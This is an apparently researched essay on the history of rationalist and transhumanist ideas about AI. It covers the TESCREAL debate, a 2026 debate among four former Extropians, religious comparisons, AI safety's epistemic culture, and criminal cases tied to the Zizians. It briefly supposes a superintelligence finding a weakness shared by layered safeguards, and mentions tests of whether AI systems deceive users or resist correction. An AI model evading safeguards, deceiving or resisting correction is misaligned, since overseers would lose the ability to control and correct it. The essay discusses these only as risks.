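3. The other views in the bundle developed from transhumanism, often through the same people, and AGI became the means of reaching the better future.
4. Old prejudices about whose minds are valuable survived along the way, so companies can harm people with little power while claiming to benefit humanity.

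Much of this genealogy is sound. Julian Huxley, who helped name transhumanism, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky alone connects several of the movements, since he argued on the Extropians list, wrote the Singularitarians' principles and founded LessWrong. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought other changes would come too soon for it to matter. In 1996 he sent the Extropians list an email that claimed Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. He apologised for it in January 2023, and later that year an Oxford investigation concluded that he did not hold racist views.

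This is evidence that some people in the movement thought about heredity and intelligence as eugenicists had, but it is weaker evidence that the movement's concern with AI came from eugenics. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about machines that design machines, and it does not depend on beliefs about human heredity. An idea can also have roots in eugenics without its later uses being eugenicist. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to measure racial bias.

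Transhumanism also differs morally from eugenics. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them against their will, while transhumanists generally want individuals to decide for themselves. Critics answer that many private choices can together put pressure on disabled people, even without a law.

The main reply was *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Brennan, who accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share some unusual premises. Both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. But Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths, while Yudkowsky wants to halt it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for these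 shared beliefs, but knowing that people hold them isn't enough to work out how they vote.

Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven views as accepting the rest. If 80% of the people in the network held each view, independently of the others, only 21% would hold all seven. Beliefs cluster in practice, so the true share would be higher, but measuring it would take a survey, and the paper relies mainly on texts, biographies and funding. Globaia, a website that summarises the paper for general readers, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. Read this way, the thesis is easier to defend but explains less about what any particular person will do.

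Torres also argues that the bundle is dangerous, because almost any harm to people alive today might seem justified if paradise for trillions of future people is at stake. Brennan answers that effective altruists spend heavily on present-day health as well as on the far future, and that the real disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from AI. Someone with the same ethics who reversed those estimates would campaign about climate change instead.

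That is a good answer to the charge that longtermists don't care about the climate, but it deals less well with the general danger, because people can be wrong about facts and act drastically on them. Brennan admits that rationalists are unusual in acting on the conclusions of moral philosophy outside the classroom, and that most of them stop short of the strangest conclusions without being able to explain why they stop where they do. Brennan also writes at length about Torres's own wish to slow or halt technological innovation, but even if that would be a disaster, it has no bearing on where the idea of AGI came from.

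### Four old Extropians in 2026

The online debate of 9 January 2026 between Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky helps test the thesis, because all four were on the same mailing list. A transhumanist who openly sides with Yudkowsky's opponents wrote the Mindplex report on the debate, but it describes a deep disagreement that neither side would have reason to invent.

In the debate, More stressed the risk of *not* using AGI, arguing that everyone now alive is going to die of ageing and AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in 2000, when he cited the daily death toll as a reason to hurry. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers train language models whose workings nobody can inspect. Others replied that today's models are only tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be a "white box" that reasons openly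 like a scientist. Such an AI would help a great deal, but even the Mindplex writer doubts that any sufficiently complex mind could be so transparent.

They also disagreed about safety. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards each stop some of what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But a superintelligence would look for a weakness that the safeguards share, and if it found one, adding more safeguards would hardly help. Yudkowsky's alternative was a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. His opponents preferred a "technological immune system" of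 defences such as vaccines, or enhancing human brains so that people could keep up.

All four still expect superintelligence to decide humanity's future, as Gebru and Torres could point out, and Brennan concedes this kind of shared premise. But the thesis is supposed to explain why people are racing to build AGI, and the four disagree about whether anyone should build it. If the same background leads one person to want AGI for its medical benefits and another to want its data centres bombed, something else has to explain the race. Profit and rivalry between companies are obvious candidates.

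### Apocalypse and salvation

Torres has also called the bundle a secular religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He described ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses as the work of people who felt alienated from a corrupt world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and hoped to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, where the perfect world runs on computers and uploading provides the new body. He also thought such promises helped robotics and AI win prestige and money.

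Geraci was writing mostly about optimists. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and people concerned with superintelligence, described both "existential hope" and "existential despair" in a 2019 article. In another article, she compared Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager and treated such thought experiments as *implicit religion*, a term for commitments that work like religious ones for people who would reject the label "religious".

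The comparison with religion fits the young Yudkowsky very well. At seventeen he offered readers an interim meaning of life, and at eighteen he was willing to see humanity die in creating something greater. The comparison also fits some rationalist practices, such as the winter solstice gathering that rationalists have held since 2011, with songs, speeches and a period of darkness. Its organisers openly modelled it on religious ceremony.

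The later forecast of extinction fits the apocalyptic pattern less well. In most apocalypses the faithful are saved, but in Yudkowsky's forecast his followers die along with everyone else. Believers also tend to trust that God will bring about the promised ending, while Yudkowsky thinks governments could still prevent the one he forecasts. The hope in this pattern is now easier to find among his opponents. The Mindplex writer wants people to regard AIs as their "mind children" and accept a future that belongs to the AIs.

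How members treat failed predictions and dissenters is better evidence than the shape of the story. A religious movement whose prophecy fails often postpones the date a little and keeps the rest. The Extropians' 2002 poll gave a date of 2017 and LessWrong's 2011 survey gave 2080, and many members have since moved their dates much closer as AI improved. The comparison is rough because the polls asked different people different questions, but expectations that move in both directions look more like an attempt to follow the evidence than a prophecy that is always about to come true. LessWrong's readers also made a dissenting post, Holden Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute, one of the most highly rated in the site's history. Yudkowsky still had considerable authority, and he once banned a subject for five years.

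None of this can settle whether the forecast is true. Any warning that the world may end will resemble older stories about the end of the world. That includes warnings about asteroid impacts, and an asteroid impact did wipe out most of the dinosaurs. The resemblance is evidence against a warning only to the extent that false warnings share it more often than true ones. Suppose that 90% of false warnings and 60% of true ones sound like religious prophecy. Someone who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true before noticing the resemblance should then lower that to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be very different to justify dismissing a warning because of how it sounds.

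The comparison with religion weakens the believers' testimony more than their argument. If people were looking for meaning or an escape from death, they might have believed in superintelligence on poor evidence, and their number and sincerity would then give an outsider little reason to agree with them. Critics would still have to answer the argument itself.

### How the community decides what counts as evidence

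In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in *First Monday* in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the community produces and spreads its claims. An epistemic culture is the set of practices through which a group decides what it knows. Their qualitative study covers online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one AI safety community, and that its recruiting and its research reinforce each other.

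Agreement within the field could grow without any new evidence because of how people enter it. A student might read the forums, take advice from an organisation that ranks AI among the most urgent problems, enter a competition, and then apply for a grant. At each stage, the people who judge her work may share the assumption that superintelligence is coming and dangerous. If she doubts it and leaves, she won't be there to judge the next student.

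The movement's funding history supports this picture, since Karnofsky had close personal ties to people at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy funded the company. The evidence from prizes is more mixed. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about AI. Few research fields offer their critics this much money. But the fund's staff would decide whether they had changed their minds, and the contest ended within weeks when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed.

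Such closed circles exist in well-established sciences too. Particle physicists train, hire and review one another, and they are still usually right about particles, because an experiment can show that they are all wrong. AI safety had almost no experiments of this kind before about 2020. It has more now, since researchers can test whether a real system deceives its users or resists correction. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone still cannot be tested this way, so the findings of Ahmed and her colleagues matter most for that claim.

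The historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier drew on the transhumanists' own writings for two studies published in 2021. One borrows its title from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". The other, "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", traces the change from the Extropians' libertarian optimism to the later fear of extinction. She argues that transhumanists have told several competing stories about how the future will differ from the past.

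This is hard to reconcile with a single ideology that kept the same content from Huxley to OpenAI. It fits the changes that dated documents record in More's principles and in the Singularity Institute's stated purpose. As is usual in intellectual history, her method is limited because prominent writers leave more texts than the people who only read them.

### The Zizians

In January 2025 a border patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont, and reporters began to write about a small group with roots in the rationalist community. Outsiders call its members Zizians, after the blogger Ziz LaSota. Newsday quotes LaSota's lawyer as saying she rejects the name. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and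 AI. The group had fallen out with the larger community years before the shootout. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against CFAR outside one of its reunions in California.

Six people have died in events that the authorities connect with the group.

| Date and place | Dead | Defendants and charges |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham: attempted murder of their landlord, Curtis Lind, and murder over Borhanian's death |
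| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko: murder and conspiracy |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder: murder |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a border patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut: Maland's murder and assaults on two other agents |

The members are accused of killing four people themselves. Two others died in shootings: Lind shot Borhanian while under attack, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Dao and Leatham are charged with murdering Borhanian because California law can hold people responsible for a death that their own violence provokes. The journalist Read wrote of at least six murders, which is more than even the prosecutors allege.

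Prosecutors told the court that Lind was attacked when Dao, Leatham and Borhanian were facing eviction from the lot where they lived in converted box trucks. Courthouse News reports that his attackers ran a sword through him and shattered part of his skull, but he survived and was due to testify at their trial. Snyder allegedly killed him to stop him from testifying, according to the reporter Hopkins.

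Michelle Zajko's case is the newest. *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports that a Pennsylvania prosecutor announced charges against her in June 2026 over her parents' deaths. He said he was "very certain" that she had been in the house and arranged the deaths, but he didn't know who her accomplices were or whether she had fired the gun. Zajko has written that she did not murder her parents. Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book* (November 2026) reports that she suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. The article also reports that everyone facing charges has pleaded not guilty. It summarises a book by a conservative activist, so it is a poor guide to the group's beliefs.

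The Vermont case, in which Youngblut could face the death penalty, has moved slowly. In September 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) described the first hearing in more than a year, at which Judge Christina Reiss criticised how slowly the government was sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and another member, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks. They face state charges over trespassing, guns and LSD. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, announced in *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition* that a federal grand jury had also indicted LaSota for possessing firearms as a fugitive, including a .50 calibre rifle. In March 2026 a judge ordered an examination of whether she was mentally competent to stand trial, according to AP.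 Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that by 12 November she was going to represent herself. Pennsylvania has charged her with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. Courthouse News noted that, as of 2025, nobody had charged her with any of the killings.

### Why such groups formed

The fullest explanation so far is by an insider. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (August 2025) draws on interviews with ten people who had been associated with such groups, and with others who knew the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners of Brennan's. This closeness made the interviews unusually candid, but it is also a reason for caution. Brennan treats some of the accusations against the Zizians as established, although no court has ruled on them.

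Besides the Zizians, Brennan discusses Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader faced accusations of abuse, and Leverage Research, an independent research organisation. Leverage's researchers developed a theory of how each person's goals and beliefs fit together. They charted one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship. Some researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one mind to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but some later took the occult literally, and even deciding who would pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic.

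Brennan traces such groups to several features of the community. The Sequences seem to promise that anyone who learns to think well can become brilliant and help save the world. This promise appeals most to people in serious trouble, who are also least able to leave a group that mistreats them. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual or forbidden means. If AI may soon kill everyone, ordinary life can seem trivial, and people without the skills for AI research may join any project that offers them a role.

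The groups also cut people off from outside opinion. At Leverage, researchers lived, worked and dated together, and kept their findings secret even from colleagues in other teams. If a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader would consult several others and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Groups with a practical task, such as the Leverage team that worked on a cryptocurrency, did better because outside results could prove them wrong.

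Brennan claims that the Zizians' beliefs caused the violence. They held an obscure version of decision theory on which one should always escalate when threatened. The idea is partly sensible, because threatening someone is pointless if everyone knows that person never gives in. But if giving in to a threat does a person 10 units of harm and fighting does 100, always fighting is better only when it deters more than 90% of threats, and it deters nobody who hasn't heard of the policy. A police officer who stops a car is also following rules that one driver's reputation will hardly change.

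People who knew members of the group told Brennan that the members had argued for this theory for years before anyone died. But Brennan acknowledges that the group has no former members to interview, so any account of what happened inside it is speculative. Prosecutors also allege ordinary motives that don't require an interest in decision theory. They say that tenants facing eviction attacked their landlord, and that someone later killed him to keep him from testifying.

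Brennan's own evidence suggests that beliefs weren't enough. Mike Blume, a member of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He sincerely believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. The people around him helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

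### A dozen people and thousands

Read calls rationalism a breeding ground for cult-like groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm beyond holding bad opinions. Nobody seems to have counted how many such groups form in other communities of similar size, so it is hard to tell whether this is a lot. The Bay Area had intense psychological groups long before LessWrong. One interviewee thought rationalists might be no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about.

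Homicide statistics don't settle the question either. The United States has had about six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would have about six killings in ten years, and the Zizians are accused of four. But most members of the community are well-educated people with office jobs, who kill much less often than average. If there were only 3,000 members, even the national rate would give fewer than two killings. All four killings also allegedly involve one small circle, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones.

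The cases therefore reveal very little about a typical member. They count against the hope that learning about bias protects people from terrible mistakes, since these groups formed among readers who had studied the subject closely. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", things one shouldn't do even with a very good argument for doing them. Yudkowsky had argued for such rules in the Sequences in October 2008. He wrote that human brains evolved to find noble reasons for selfish acts, so a person who concludes that a murder would serve the greater good has probably made a mistake in their reasoning.
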